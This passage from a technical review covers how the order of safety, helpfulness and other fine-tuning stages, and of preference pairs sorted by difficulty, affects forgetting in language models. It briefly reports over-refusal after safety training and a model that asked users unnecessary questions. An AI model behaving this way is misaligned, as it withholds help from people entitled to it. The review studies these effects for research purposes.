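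These results seem to contradict the 95.9% harmlessness accuracy that Bhandari and colleagues found on PKU-SafeRLHF after helpfulness training. The studies used different helpfulness data and base models, but the discrepancy may also come from how they measured harmlessness. A model may still rank a prewritten refusal above a prewritten unsafe answer, yet write a different unsafe answer when prompted.

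In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that use tools. In this study, safety means acting carefully on legitimate requests. For example, if a user asks to increase a patient's dose without saying by how much, a safe agent asks before changing the record. Plaut trained four models with DPO on 72 simulated tasks and tested them on another 72, repeating this with three seeds. For each trained model, one AI evaluator supplied the training preferences and a different one scored the tests.

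To express how much of the first stage survives, Plaut defines persistence:

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H \text{ only})}{\text{Safety}(S \text{ only}) - \text{Safety}(H \text{ only})}$$

$S$ is safety training and $H$ is helpfulness training. Zero means that the second stage left the model no safer than helpfulness training alone would have, and one means that the second stage took nothing away. The same formula with the roles swapped gives the persistence of helpfulness. It also works on the accuracies and rates from the other two studies, which makes them roughly comparable:

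| Setting | Source of preferences | Safety persistence | Helpfulness persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, stored answers | Human | 78% | 62% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, stored answers | Human | 101% | 38% |
| Chat, new answers | Human for safety, AI for helpfulness | 35% | 64% |
| Tool use, new actions | AI | 84% | 4–11% |

Safety outlasts helpfulness in three of the four settings, and the exception is the only one that tested new chat answers to harmful requests. One likely reason is that an agent can be cautious and still score fairly well on helpfulness. An agent that asks for the missing dose typically gets two of three helpfulness points, so helpfulness training does little to discourage asking. But a chat model that refuses a harmful request gives the user no help, so training that rewards fuller answers can weaken the refusal.

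Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Training on the average of both scores did not avoid the trade-off either. Changes in safety and helpfulness fell along one downward line across all configurations ($R^2 = 0.77$), including these combined runs. However, the combined runs used only 2,000 to 3,600 pairs, compared with at least 10,000 for each single objective.

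### Safety tuning before or after other tasks

In many pipelines, safety training is followed by training on an ordinary task instead of a second preference objective. Ung and colleagues studied this case in 2024 using supervised fine-tuning on labelled answers, so their results concern imitation, not preference training. They paired three capability tasks (school science and two sets of commonsense questions) with three safety tasks. ToxiGen asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic, BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people, and SaFeRDialogues teaches the model to respond gracefully to criticism of an unsafe reply. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on each of the nine pairs in both orders, with three seeds.

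The safety task lost more accuracy than the capability task in all nine pairs. On average, safety accuracy fell 17.9 points when a capability task followed, and capability accuracy fell 3.8 points when a safety task followed. Training on safety last instead of first lowered final capability accuracy by 3.5 points on average and raised final safety accuracy by 17.8 points.

The losses ranged from under one point to 47. Scores on SaFeRDialogues, the only task with free-form answers, fell by at most 4.4 points. BBQ scores fell by more than 40 points after two of the capability tasks, though some of that drop may be due to confusion about how to choose among the answer options. BBQ and ToxiGen also ended in sharper minima than the capability tasks, and curvature explained 85% of the differences in forgetting, though across only six tasks.

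Ung and colleagues also asked whether forgetting fell equally on different groups. For a safety task $A$ and a group $g$, they define

$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_{A,g} = \text{Forgetting}_{A,g} - \text{Forgetting}_{A}$$

This is the drop in accuracy on examples about that group minus the drop on the whole task. The largest difference was 10.1 points. After training on yes-or-no commonsense questions, accuracy on ToxiGen fell by 38 points overall and by about 48 on statements about Muslims.

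Some group will always come out worst, even if only by chance, so the recurrence of the same groups is more convincing than any single worst result. Scores on statements about Muslims fell the most after all three capability tasks, and those on statements about Jewish and Native American people were among the five worst of thirteen each time. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were always among the four worst of nine categories. A model can therefore pass a safety test that averages across groups after later training, even though its protection of particular groups has dropped much further than the average.

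### Choosing which objective goes last

A developer must first decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness should take priority when they conflict, because training on one before the other does not give it priority. *SPA* (2025) treats harmlessness as a strict priority and optimizes helpfulness only among models that are already as harmless as possible. A plain second stage of DPO on helpfulness has no such constraint, so it can undo the harmlessness learned in the first stage.

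For chat models, training harmlessness last is the safer default if harmful answers are worse than unhelpful ones. Helpfulness can go last if the harmlessness data give a strong signal and tests on newly written answers confirm that the model still refuses harmful requests. If the objectives overlap as much as instruction following and honesty did, the order can be chosen for convenience.

A final safety stage can make a model much less helpful or barely affect its helpfulness. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding harmlessness after helpfulness lowered the helpfulness win rate from 77.2% to 62.4%. Sun and colleagues trained two models with DPO on the same kind of safety data. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% to 41.2% on instruction following, while Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 64.3% to 63.2%. The safety training also changed Llama more, raising its score on one test of harmful requests by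 41 points, compared with 19 for Qwen. The loss seems to grow with how much the stage changes the model, so a developer has to measure it on the model in question.

The order in which a model learns to decline harmful requests and to admit when it does not know an answer also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared both orders. Teaching safety refusals first greatly reduced general ability and the number of correct answers, whereas the reverse order preserved these and still taught both kinds of refusal.

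Some developers introduce safety material before preference training starts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) placed the same safety text either before or after ordinary web text near the end of pretraining and then trained with DPO. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, DPO reduced refusals by an average of 2.6 points when the safety text came last and 12.7 points when it came first. This does not imply that all safety material should come late, since *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models complied with harmless requests more often when it was introduced earlier.

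Better data can make safety depend less on training order. Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary safety prompts with 5,856 prompts that each combined a harmless request with a harmful one, so that the best answer helps with one part and refuses the other. Over 99% of answers to harmful requests were then safe in either order, although the helpfulness win rate was still higher when helpfulness was trained last (73.2%) than when it was trained first (64.4%). The safety figure may be too high, since the same classifier selected the training answers and graded the test.

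In RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness can also interfere with each other in the reward model, which has to learn both. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on mixed data often scored well below those trained on a single objective. Combining both objectives in one reward removes the need to order them but may give the language model a worse reward signal.

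The tests a developer needs depend on which training stage came last. After a safety stage, the main warning sign is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes this as a frequent effect of safety training that current methods only partly reduce. Other abilities can still decline when over-refusal is low. When Kumar and colleagues ordered safety pairs by difficulty, over-refusal stayed near zero, but general knowledge scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

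After a helpfulness stage, it is essential to test the model's new responses to a set of harmful requests and to report results for each group of requests as well as the average. Helpfulness can also go wrong in ways that a refusal test will not catch. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, until its developers added penalties to the reward.

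They also collected new human ratings every two weeks to keep their AI judge calibrated. Raters cared most about complete answers when comparing early checkpoints, and more about focused answers when comparing later ones. A judge calibrated before the final stage may therefore misjudge the resulting model.

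## Ordering preference pairs by difficulty

Within one objective, such as harmlessness, a developer can still choose which preference pairs the model trains on first. Most researchers go from easy pairs to hard ones. They have to decide what makes a pair hard, how quickly to add hard pairs, and whether to update DPO's reference model during training. In one careful experiment with safety pairs, such a schedule more than halved the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar prompts. On reasoning problems with automatic checks, the order of examples made almost no difference. Most of this research measures the quality of the finished model, and very little measures forgetting.

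### What counts as a hard pair

A pair can be hard because the two answers are almost equally good, or because the model tends to write something like the worse one. These two meanings of "hard" can put the same pair at opposite ends of a curriculum. Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. The preferred answer declines and suggests talking to the partner, while the rejected answer recommends a tracking app. There are at least four ways to score this pair's difficulty.

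The simplest measure of a pair's difficulty is the gap between a judge's scores for the two answers. If an AI judge gives them 8 and 3 out of 10, the gap is 5 and the pair is easy. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, use this gap because popular preference datasets already contain the scores, so it needs no extra computation.

Curri-DPO (Kumar et al., 2024) uses ranks instead. A judge ranks four answers to each prompt, and the best answer forms an easy pair with the fourth, a medium pair with the third and a hard pair with the second. If the other two answers to the question about the messages were even worse than the tracking app answer, that answer would rank second and its pair with the best answer would count as hard.

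A developer can also score the complexity of the prompt separately from how easy the two answers are to tell apart, and place each pair on a grid using both scores. A pair with a short question and clearly different answers is easy on both measures.

Staged-Competence, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, depends on what the model writes before training. They sample one answer $\hat{y}$ from the model and convert it and the two stored answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The score is

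$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

A cosine similarity near 1 means that two texts are similar. If the untrained model recommends an app, as the rejected answer does, its answer might have a similarity of 0.35 to the preferred answer and 0.80 to the rejected one. The difference is 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45, and a low difference means that the pair is hard.

| Score | Result for this pair | Place in the order | Comparable across prompts? |
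|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score gap | 5 | Early | Yes, if one judge uses the same scale throughout |
| Rank gap within the prompt | First against second | Late | No |
| Prompt complexity and distinguishability | Simple prompt, distinct answers | Early | Yes on each axis, but not as a single order |
| Closeness of the model's own answer | −0.45 | Late | Yes, for that one model |

Ranks don't show how far apart the answers are, so they can't be used to compare pairs across prompts. Four answers to another prompt might score 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7, and Curri-DPO would still treat the first and fourth as an easy pair. With the grid, the developer has to decide which axis takes priority, because a complex prompt with very different answers and a simple prompt with similar answers each have one easy feature and one hard one.

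The score based on the model's own answer is comparable across prompts but noisy. Kumar and colleagues sampled only one answer per prompt, so a second sample could change a pair's place in the order. Their small embedding model processes only the first 256 tokens of each text. Its similarity scores may reflect topic as much as attitude, since a refusal and a set of instructions can share much of their vocabulary.

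Another drawback of score gaps is that the hardest pairs are also the most likely to be mislabeled. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Lin and colleagues who measured the alignment tax) examined this with summaries for which human raters had recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The less confident the raters were, the less often a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge agreed with their choice. Human labels should also be less reliable for hard pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose the worse answer about 38% of the time when the reward gap is only half a point.

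Ordering pairs from easy to hard by score gap therefore also orders them from clean to noisy labels. If this order helps, the reason may be that the model trains on the doubtful labels only after it has learned the general pattern. A difficulty score based on the model's own answer has no such direct link to label noise. It places the invented pair late, even though few raters would dispute that pair's label.

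### How quickly to add hard pairs

One option is to sort the pairs and go through them once in order, or several times. The alternative is a growing pool, which Kumar and colleagues adapted from machine translation. The developer ranks all $N$ pairs from easiest to hardest and gives each a difficulty $d = (\text{rank}-1)/(N-1)$, which runs from 0 to 1. At step $t$ of $T$, each batch comes only from pairs with $d \le c(t)$, where

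$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

The constant $c_0$ sets the pool's starting size. Kumar and colleagues use 0.01, so training begins with the easiest 1% of pairs. The pool then grows to 50% of all pairs after a quarter of training, 71% after half and 100% at the end, with only 13% added in the last quarter. This slowdown is deliberate, because each pair comes up less often as the pool grows, so the model needs longer to learn the new ones.

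The schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. A pair of difficulty $d$ joins the pool when $t/T$ is about $d^2$, and from then on it competes with all the others in the pool. If every batch is an even random sample of the pool, and training is long enough for $E$ passes through the full dataset, the expected number of appearances is roughly

$$E\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2E(1-d)$$

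With five passes, the model sees the easiest pairs about ten times, the middle ones five times, and a pair at the ninetieth percentile once. The hardest third of the data gets only a ninth of the training. A growing pool therefore partly filters out hard pairs. If it beats a random order, the cause could be the order or the lower weight on difficult or mislabelled pairs.

### Whether to renew the reference model

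Curri-DPO and Staged-Competence divide the preference pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty. The model trained in one stage becomes the reference model for the next, whereas ordinary DPO keeps the same reference model throughout.

Renewing the reference restores the strength of DPO's updates, which shrink as the model learns a pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Kumar and colleagues used, the factor that scales each update falls from 0.5 to below 0.05 once the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown by 30. Training on easy pairs can also widen the gap on similar hard pairs, which would then get weak updates if the reference stayed the same. After a renewal, every pair starts its stage with a factor of 0.5.

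The disadvantage is that the loss no longer ties the model to its original state. Kumar and colleagues found that Staged-Competence produced an average gap about 2.5 times that of standard DPO, with jumps when the reference changed. A large gap might help the model keep the preference through later training, as the strong harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF seemed to do, but the larger change in the model might also damage other abilities. Kumar and colleagues did not train the models on a further objective, so their results do not show how well the safety gains would last.

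### Five schedules on the same safety pairs

Kumar and colleagues compared five schedules using two sets of human safety comparisons. They used an AI judge to keep only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. They trained LoRA adapters for versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi without built-in refusals, at 8 to 9 billion parameters, and ran each schedule with three seeds. The schedules used equal numbers of training steps, except on Yi, where Staged-Competence used four passes per stage instead of five.

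An AI judge then counted harmful answers on three public sets of harmful requests that differ from the training prompts. These are the averages over the three sets, in percent:

| Schedule | Reference renewed | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | No | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | No | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Growing pool | No | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
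| Curri-DPO: three stages, shuffled within each | Yes | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence: three stages, growing pool in each | Yes | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence lowered the average by 13.6 points compared with standard DPO. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain this difference. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 answers, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed a harmful answer, which makes every schedule look slightly safer than it is. Models trained with Staged-Competence also resisted deliberate attempts to get around their refusals better than models trained with standard DPO.

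On average, the growing pool and the three stages with renewal reduce harmful answers almost independently. The pool cuts them by nine to ten points with or without the stages, and the stages cut them by about four points with or without the pool. The pool's larger average effect comes entirely from Qwen. For Llama and Yi, the pool alone and the stages alone give nearly identical results.

Curri-DPO combines renewal with stages that run from easy to hard, so the effects of order and renewal are harder to separate. A fixed easy-to-hard order without renewal did almost as well as Curri-DPO (19.3% against 19.1%), which suggests that renewal adds little to a simple ordering. Renewal may matter more with a growing pool, where training in stages lowered the average from 13.9% to 9.9%. But splitting the pool into stages also tripled the hardest third's share of training, from a ninth to a third,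 which could account for the gain. The best schedule therefore gave hard pairs more weight than the single pool did, which counts against the idea that growing pools work only by neglecting those pairs.

Two further runs would help settle the question. One would update the reference model between three random thirds of the data, to test the effect of the updates without any ordering. The other would train on the pairs from hardest to easiest, to test whether the direction matters or whether grouping pairs of similar difficulty is enough.

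The benefit also varies with the model and the amount of data. In single-seed runs on Qwen models, Staged-Competence beat standard DPO by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. With three quarters of the pairs, it matched or beat standard DPO trained on all of them. With half the pairs, it still did so for Llama, but Qwen gave harmful answers about 46% of the time, compared with 33% for standard DPO on the full data.

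Kumar and colleagues report that the gain was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in training. The rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for the others. These are similar relative reductions, 75% and 73%, so the rare categories improved by more percentage points mainly because they started from a higher rate. Individual categories varied widely, with a reduction of 88% for illegal activity but only 46% for privacy violations.

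Models that already have safety training have much less room to improve. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ordinary releases of the three models, the models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers at most 6.7% of the time on any test. Staged-Competence matched or slightly improved on these rates.

### Training hard pairs with a different loss

Some developers avoid the scheduling problem by discarding pairs with a small score gap. Pang and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI judges scored the answers. They divided the pairs into three groups by score gap and used DPO to train a Llama model on 5,000 pairs from each group. Models trained on pairs with larger gaps performed better in chat.

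A likely cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 30. The gap grows by 20, so the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred answer. This is more likely to happen when the answers are similar, because they share many words and an update that suppresses one tends to suppress the other.

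Pang and colleagues therefore keep the hard pairs but train on them with a different loss. In their method, MixDPO, the model first trains with DPO on the easier pairs, sorted from the largest gap to the smallest. For pairs with a gap below 0.5, it then learns to imitate only the preferred answer. Imitation directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, so it cannot cause the problem just described.

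With the Llama model, MixDPO had a win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chat prompts, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO, after correcting for answer length. But on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, MixDPO's win rate was 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO. With a Mistral model, MixDPO beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and roughly matched it on Arena-Hard.

At a threshold of 0.5, about a tenth of the pairs count as hard. Raising the threshold to 1.0 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5, which moves about half of the pairs to imitation, lowered the win rate to 3.8%. Both are worse than plain DPO. A developer who uses this method should choose the threshold on separate validation prompts and keep the imitation stage small, because that stage trains on fixed answers from other models. The supervised training that caused severe forgetting in the experiments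 by Chen and colleagues also used another model's answers.

### Ordering the reward model's data

In RLHF, a curriculum over preference pairs affects the language model only through the reward model's scores. Lin and colleagues built such a curriculum for AI feedback. They created pairs whose difficulty they could predict, so they didn't have to score it.

The reward model trains in four stages of equal size. For the first, a language model is prompted to write one good answer and one bad one, so the difference is usually obvious. The second stage pairs an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, and the third pairs a deliberately good answer with an ordinary one. The last stage pairs two ordinary answers, and a larger model judges which is better. The other stages don't need a judge because their labels follow from the instructions. These automatic labels were wrong in 11% to 15% of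 the pairs that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote for the two middle stages, but in under 4% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Language models then trained with PPO against the finished reward models. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's, averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation:

| Training data for the reward model | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
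|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 83 | 88 |
| Four stages, easy to hard | 91 | 93 |
| Four stages, shuffled | 84 | 86 |
| Four stages, hard to easy | 79 | 81 |

This is stronger evidence that direction matters than the DPO experiments provide, because the easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy runs use the same pairs. Difficulty may not be the reason, though. The easy-to-hard order ends with ordinary answers, which most resemble what the language model will write during reinforcement learning. The reverse order ends with exaggerated good and bad answers, and a reward model that trains on those last may forget the finer distinctions it learned earlier. If so, the result shows forgetting in the reward model rather than a benefit from starting with easy pairs.

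The shuffled run apparently changes the order of whole stages. A better control would mix all four kinds of pair in every batch, since a developer without a curriculum would do that. The method of scoring difficulty seems to matter less. When Lin and colleagues sorted the same pairs by the reward model's score gaps, average win rates were 0.3 to 1.3 points below those of the four-stage method, and the process took much more compute.

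### Ordering users instead of pairs

Users have different preferences, so a developer may have one reward model per user and can choose the order in which to train on these models. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied this choice with simulated robots and scripted users. Each user preferred a certain running speed, sometimes combined with a certain energy use or height. A reward model learned each user's preferences from pairwise comparisons.

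Some of these reward models were accurate, but training a policy on them directly was almost impossible. When a user wanted the robot to run at speed 5, direct training left satisfaction at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with eight times as many steps. A policy trained for someone who wants a moderate speed is a much better starting point.

Their method, CurriPO, saves the policy after each training stage and tests every saved policy with every user's reward model. It sets aside users whom no saved policy serves reasonably well yet. From the remaining users, it picks the one who is currently served worst and continues training from the saved policy that suits that user best. The saved policies therefore form a branching tree rather than a single sequence. After training, each user gets the saved policy that scores highest with their own reward model.

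CurriPO reached 1.2 to 2.1 times the average satisfaction of the strongest alternative. Randomising the order greatly reduced satisfaction for the users who were hardest to serve. Training in one unbranched chain was also worse, and reduced average satisfaction in one environment from 0.51 to 0.31 for 100 users who differed only in preferred speed.

The tree avoids forgetting because later training never replaces an earlier policy. A developer who releases a single chat model does not have this option. The test for readiness, which postpones an objective until some version of the model already does moderately well on it, might still carry over to language models.

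### No benefit on deductive reasoning

Reasoning problems seem ideal for an easy-to-hard order, since long solutions consist of short steps. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested this with artificial problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. They measured difficulty by the number of reasoning steps or quantities to combine in arithmetic word problems, and by the number of people described in logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. They trained models on the easier levels and tested them on harder, unseen ones.

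They used six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and trained them both by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Their five types of schedule included easy to hard, hard to easy and evenly random, all with the same number of updates. None was consistently better than random order. With GRPO, for example, the smallest Llama model trained on problems of one to five steps and reached these accuracies, in percent:

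| Steps in the problem | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| 5 | 39 | 90 | 91 |
| 6 | 16 | 87 | 86 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 63 |
| 11 or more | 3 | 27 | 28 |

Training improved performance greatly, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. Although the easy-to-hard schedule presented one level at a time, performance on one-step problems did not visibly decline, perhaps because every longer problem also exercises the single steps.

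GRPO may partly explain the result, because it gets no training signal from problems that the model always solves or always fails. Most of the signal in a random batch therefore comes from problems of intermediate difficulty, and these change as the model improves. DPO has a weaker version of this effect, but its largest updates come from the pairs that the model ranks most strongly against their labels, including mislabelled pairs.

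That explanation does not cover the supervised runs, where order also made no consistent difference. The absence of label noise might explain those results. All solutions and checks in these experiments were correct, so there were no doubtful examples to postpone. If easy-to-hard schedules help preference training mainly by delaying or reducing exposure to bad labels, they should do little on clean data, which is what Mordig and colleagues found. They caution that larger models, other learning rates or noisier problems could give different results, and that a curriculum could speed up learning without changing the final score.

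### Checking for forgetting

A better final score does not show that a schedule preserved the model's earlier abilities. Kumar and colleagues tested general abilities, but they compared Staged-Competence with standard DPO instead of the starting model. The small losses in general knowledge reported earlier are therefore losses beyond any that standard DPO causes. On HellaSwag, Llama scored 3.2 points lower with Staged-Competence than with standard DPO, while the other two models scored slightly higher. These losses are modest next to the safety gains, and Kumar and colleagues consider general ability preserved, but their comparison cannot detect any loss that both methods share.

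The reward-model study by Lin and colleagues does include scores from before training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary AI feedback | Easy-to-hard reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 42.3 | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| Llama 8B | 68.2 | 66.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 77.0 | 75.4 | 78.8 |

The usual method lost about a point and a half each time, while the curriculum lost nothing. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all changed by less than one point, which is within the sampling error of a test with about 1,300 questions.

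Lin and colleagues argue that starting with easy comparisons keeps early training stable, so the language model does not overwrite its general knowledge. This is not entirely convincing, because only the reward model trains on the comparisons in that order, and it is finished before the language model starts training against it. A more accurate reward could still reduce forgetting, for instance by leaving the language model fewer errors to exploit. The two methods also use different pairs, so the MMLU difference may come from the data instead of the order.

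A developer can find out whether a difficulty order causes or prevents forgetting by testing on pairs from every difficulty level after each stage. Falling scores on the easy pairs would be a reason to replay those pairs or restart the schedule.

The comparison run should use the same pairs in random order and show each pair as often as the curriculum does. For a curriculum that draws from a growing pool, this means sampling a pair of difficulty $d$ in proportion to $1-d$ throughout training. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell whether the model benefited from seeing the hard pairs later or from seeing them less often.

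## Protecting earlier tasks with rehearsal, restarts and weight penalties

An easy-to-hard schedule can cause forgetting, because the later stages may contain nothing that maintains the easy skills. Developers can repeat the schedule, replay some earlier material (rehearsal), or penalise changes to the weights that earlier tasks rely on. They can also prepare a model for later training before they know what that training will contain. In two experiments comparing amounts of rehearsal, about 2% worked nearly as well as larger amounts, or better than them.

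### How hard problems can displace easy skills

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, trained models on maths problems one difficulty level at a time, apparently by imitating worked solutions. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who tested every order of three tasks.) In one case, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used the right method for an easy problem after training on the first level. After training on the harder levels, which contained more problems about sums, it treated the same problem as a sum and got it wrong.

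Their theory gives each level $t$ a bowl-shaped loss, $\frac{L_t}{2}\|\theta-\theta_t^*\|^2$. The weights $\theta_t^*$ are the best ones for that level, and the curvature $L_t$ is larger for harder levels. With step size $\eta$, training on a level moves the weights to

$$\theta_t = \frac{\theta_{t-1} + \eta L_t\,\theta_t^*}{1+\eta L_t}$$

This is a weighted average of the previous weights and the new level's best weights. The weights move further when the new loss is steeper.

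Suppose the model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and the step size is 1. The easy task has curvature 1 and its lowest loss at a weight of 1, while the hard task has curvature 4 and its lowest loss at 2. Training on the easy task moves the weight to 0.5, and training on the hard task then moves it to 1.7. The table compares this order with the reverse order and with joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses.

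| Training | Final weight | Loss on easy task | Loss on hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, then hard | 1.7 | 0.245 | 0.18 |
| Hard, then easy | 1.3 | 0.045 | 0.98 |
| Both together | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a curriculum cannot avoid forgetting when its tasks have different best weights. However, they define forgetting as the average loss above each task's own minimum. Joint training never stops training on any task, yet it scores 0.20 on this measure, barely less than the 0.21 for easy-to-hard training. The measure therefore mostly reflects a conflict between the tasks that no order can remove.

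Backward transfer, measured here in loss, isolates the effect of later training. In the easy-to-hard order, the easy task's loss rises from 0.125 to 0.245. In the reverse order, the hard task's loss rises from 0.32 to 0.98. Easy-to-hard is the better order here because the hard task, whose loss rises more steeply with error, comes last.

By this second measure, training can avoid forgetting even when the tasks' best weights differ. If the hard task's best weight were 1.2 instead of 2, easy-to-hard training would end at a weight of 1.06, and the second stage would cut the easy task's loss from 0.125 to 0.002. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, this would still count as forgetting.

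They also argue that a curriculum speeds up learning only if its tasks have different best weights, so learning faster means some forgetting. Their theorem does not require the best weights to differ. It assumes that the two sets are close together, and its estimate of the time saved is largest when they coincide.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss of the current task:

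$$L_t(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,\text{old}})^2$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's predictions on earlier data depend on weight $i$. The penalty discourages changes to weights that matter to earlier tasks and barely restricts the others. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's overall strength.

In the one-weight example, full training on the hard task without a penalty leaves the weight at 2, with an easy loss of 0.5 and a hard loss of zero. The theory's version of EWC pulls the weight back towards the easy task's best value. With $\lambda = 1$ the weight ends at 1.8, the same value as joint training. Yang and colleagues state that this $\lambda$ reduces forgetting to zero, but their derivation drops a constant, and on their own measure forgetting falls only from 0.25 to 0.20. With $\lambda = 4$ the weight ends at 1.5, the hard loss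 is 0.5 and the measure rises to 0.31, which is worse than having no penalty.

Their practical method, IV-EWC, changes EWC in two ways. First, it computes the Fisher information from selected examples, adding 100 per level. It selects them with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the model. Second, it weakens the penalty as training continues, to half its initial strength at the third level and a third at the fourth. Hard problems usually require the easy skills too, so a strong penalty late in training could hold back new learning for little benefit.

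They tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, each divided into four or five levels, and averaged four runs for each combination of model and problem set. The table shows averages over all nine combinations. Forgetting is the percentage by which average accuracy on a level falls between the end of training on that level and the end of all training.

| Method | Forgetting (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
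|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.3 | 64.9 |
| Replay of 100 random examples from the previous level | 1.8 | 64.4 |
| A-GEM, which adjusts updates that conflict with stored examples | 1.0 | 64.2 |
| EWC | 0.7 | 65.5 |
| IV-EWC | −0.7 | 65.9 |

Yang and colleagues report that IV-EWC reduces forgetting by 162%. A 100% reduction would mean no forgetting, and a larger one means that scores on earlier levels rose. The figure is an average of nine relative changes, and it is large mainly because the original losses were small. In one combination, a loss of 1.06% became a gain of 1.03%, which counts as a 197% reduction. On average, a loss of 1.3% became a gain of 0.7%.

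The gain in final accuracy is about one percentage point, and ordinary EWC achieves more than half of it. The experiment is a mild test of forgetting, because training on a level often failed to raise accuracy on that level. It does not show whether the penalty would protect against losses of 20 points or more, which other supervised training has caused.

The poor result for replay depends on which examples the model replayed. Replaying random examples from only the previous level increased forgetting in seven of the nine combinations. In a separate experiment with the smaller Qwen model, Yang and colleagues kept examples from every earlier level, which cut forgetting from 1.2% to 0.8%. Choosing the examples by influence lowered it to 0.5%. Final accuracy hardly changed, so the choice of examples affected retention of earlier levels more than overall learning.

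### Restarting the easy-to-hard pass

A simpler remedy is to return to the easy examples at the start of each pass through the data. In *CLewR*, Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026) did this with stored pairs of better and worse translations. They counted a pair as hard if its two translations were similar, sorted all the pairs once from easy to hard, and used the same order in each of three passes. Curri-DPO, by contrast, stops using its easy pairs after the first stage.

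They compared this schedule with ordinary training for three preference methods. DPOP is a variant of DPO that keeps the reference model. CPO drops the reference model and also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. ARPO is a version of CPO that penalises the rejected answer less when it is similar to the preferred one. The table shows the quality of translations from six Romance languages into English, measured by BLEU, which scores phrase overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

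| Method | Gemma 9B: ordinary, restarts | Qwen 7B: ordinary, restarts | Llama 8B: ordinary, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | 33.2, 31.9 | 33.1, 30.6 | 35.8, 35.5 |
| CPO | 36.4, 40.3 | 31.7, 36.3 | 10.4, 13.1 |
| ARPO | 37.7, 40.4 | 32.1, 36.7 | 35.9, 38.0 |

The schedule helped CPO and ARPO but not DPOP, the method closest to DPO, so these results give little support for restarts in ordinary DPO. Dragomir and colleagues suspect that the reference model weakens DPOP's training signal.

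They present restarts as a way to prevent the model from forgetting easy examples, but they measured overall translation quality, which could improve for other reasons. A fourth model, already specialised for translation, trained for only one pass, so it had no restart. With CPO, the easy-to-hard order still raised its BLEU score for translation out of English from 36.4 to 37.7. Running the easy-to-hard order once and then shuffling the later passes would show how much the restarts contribute.

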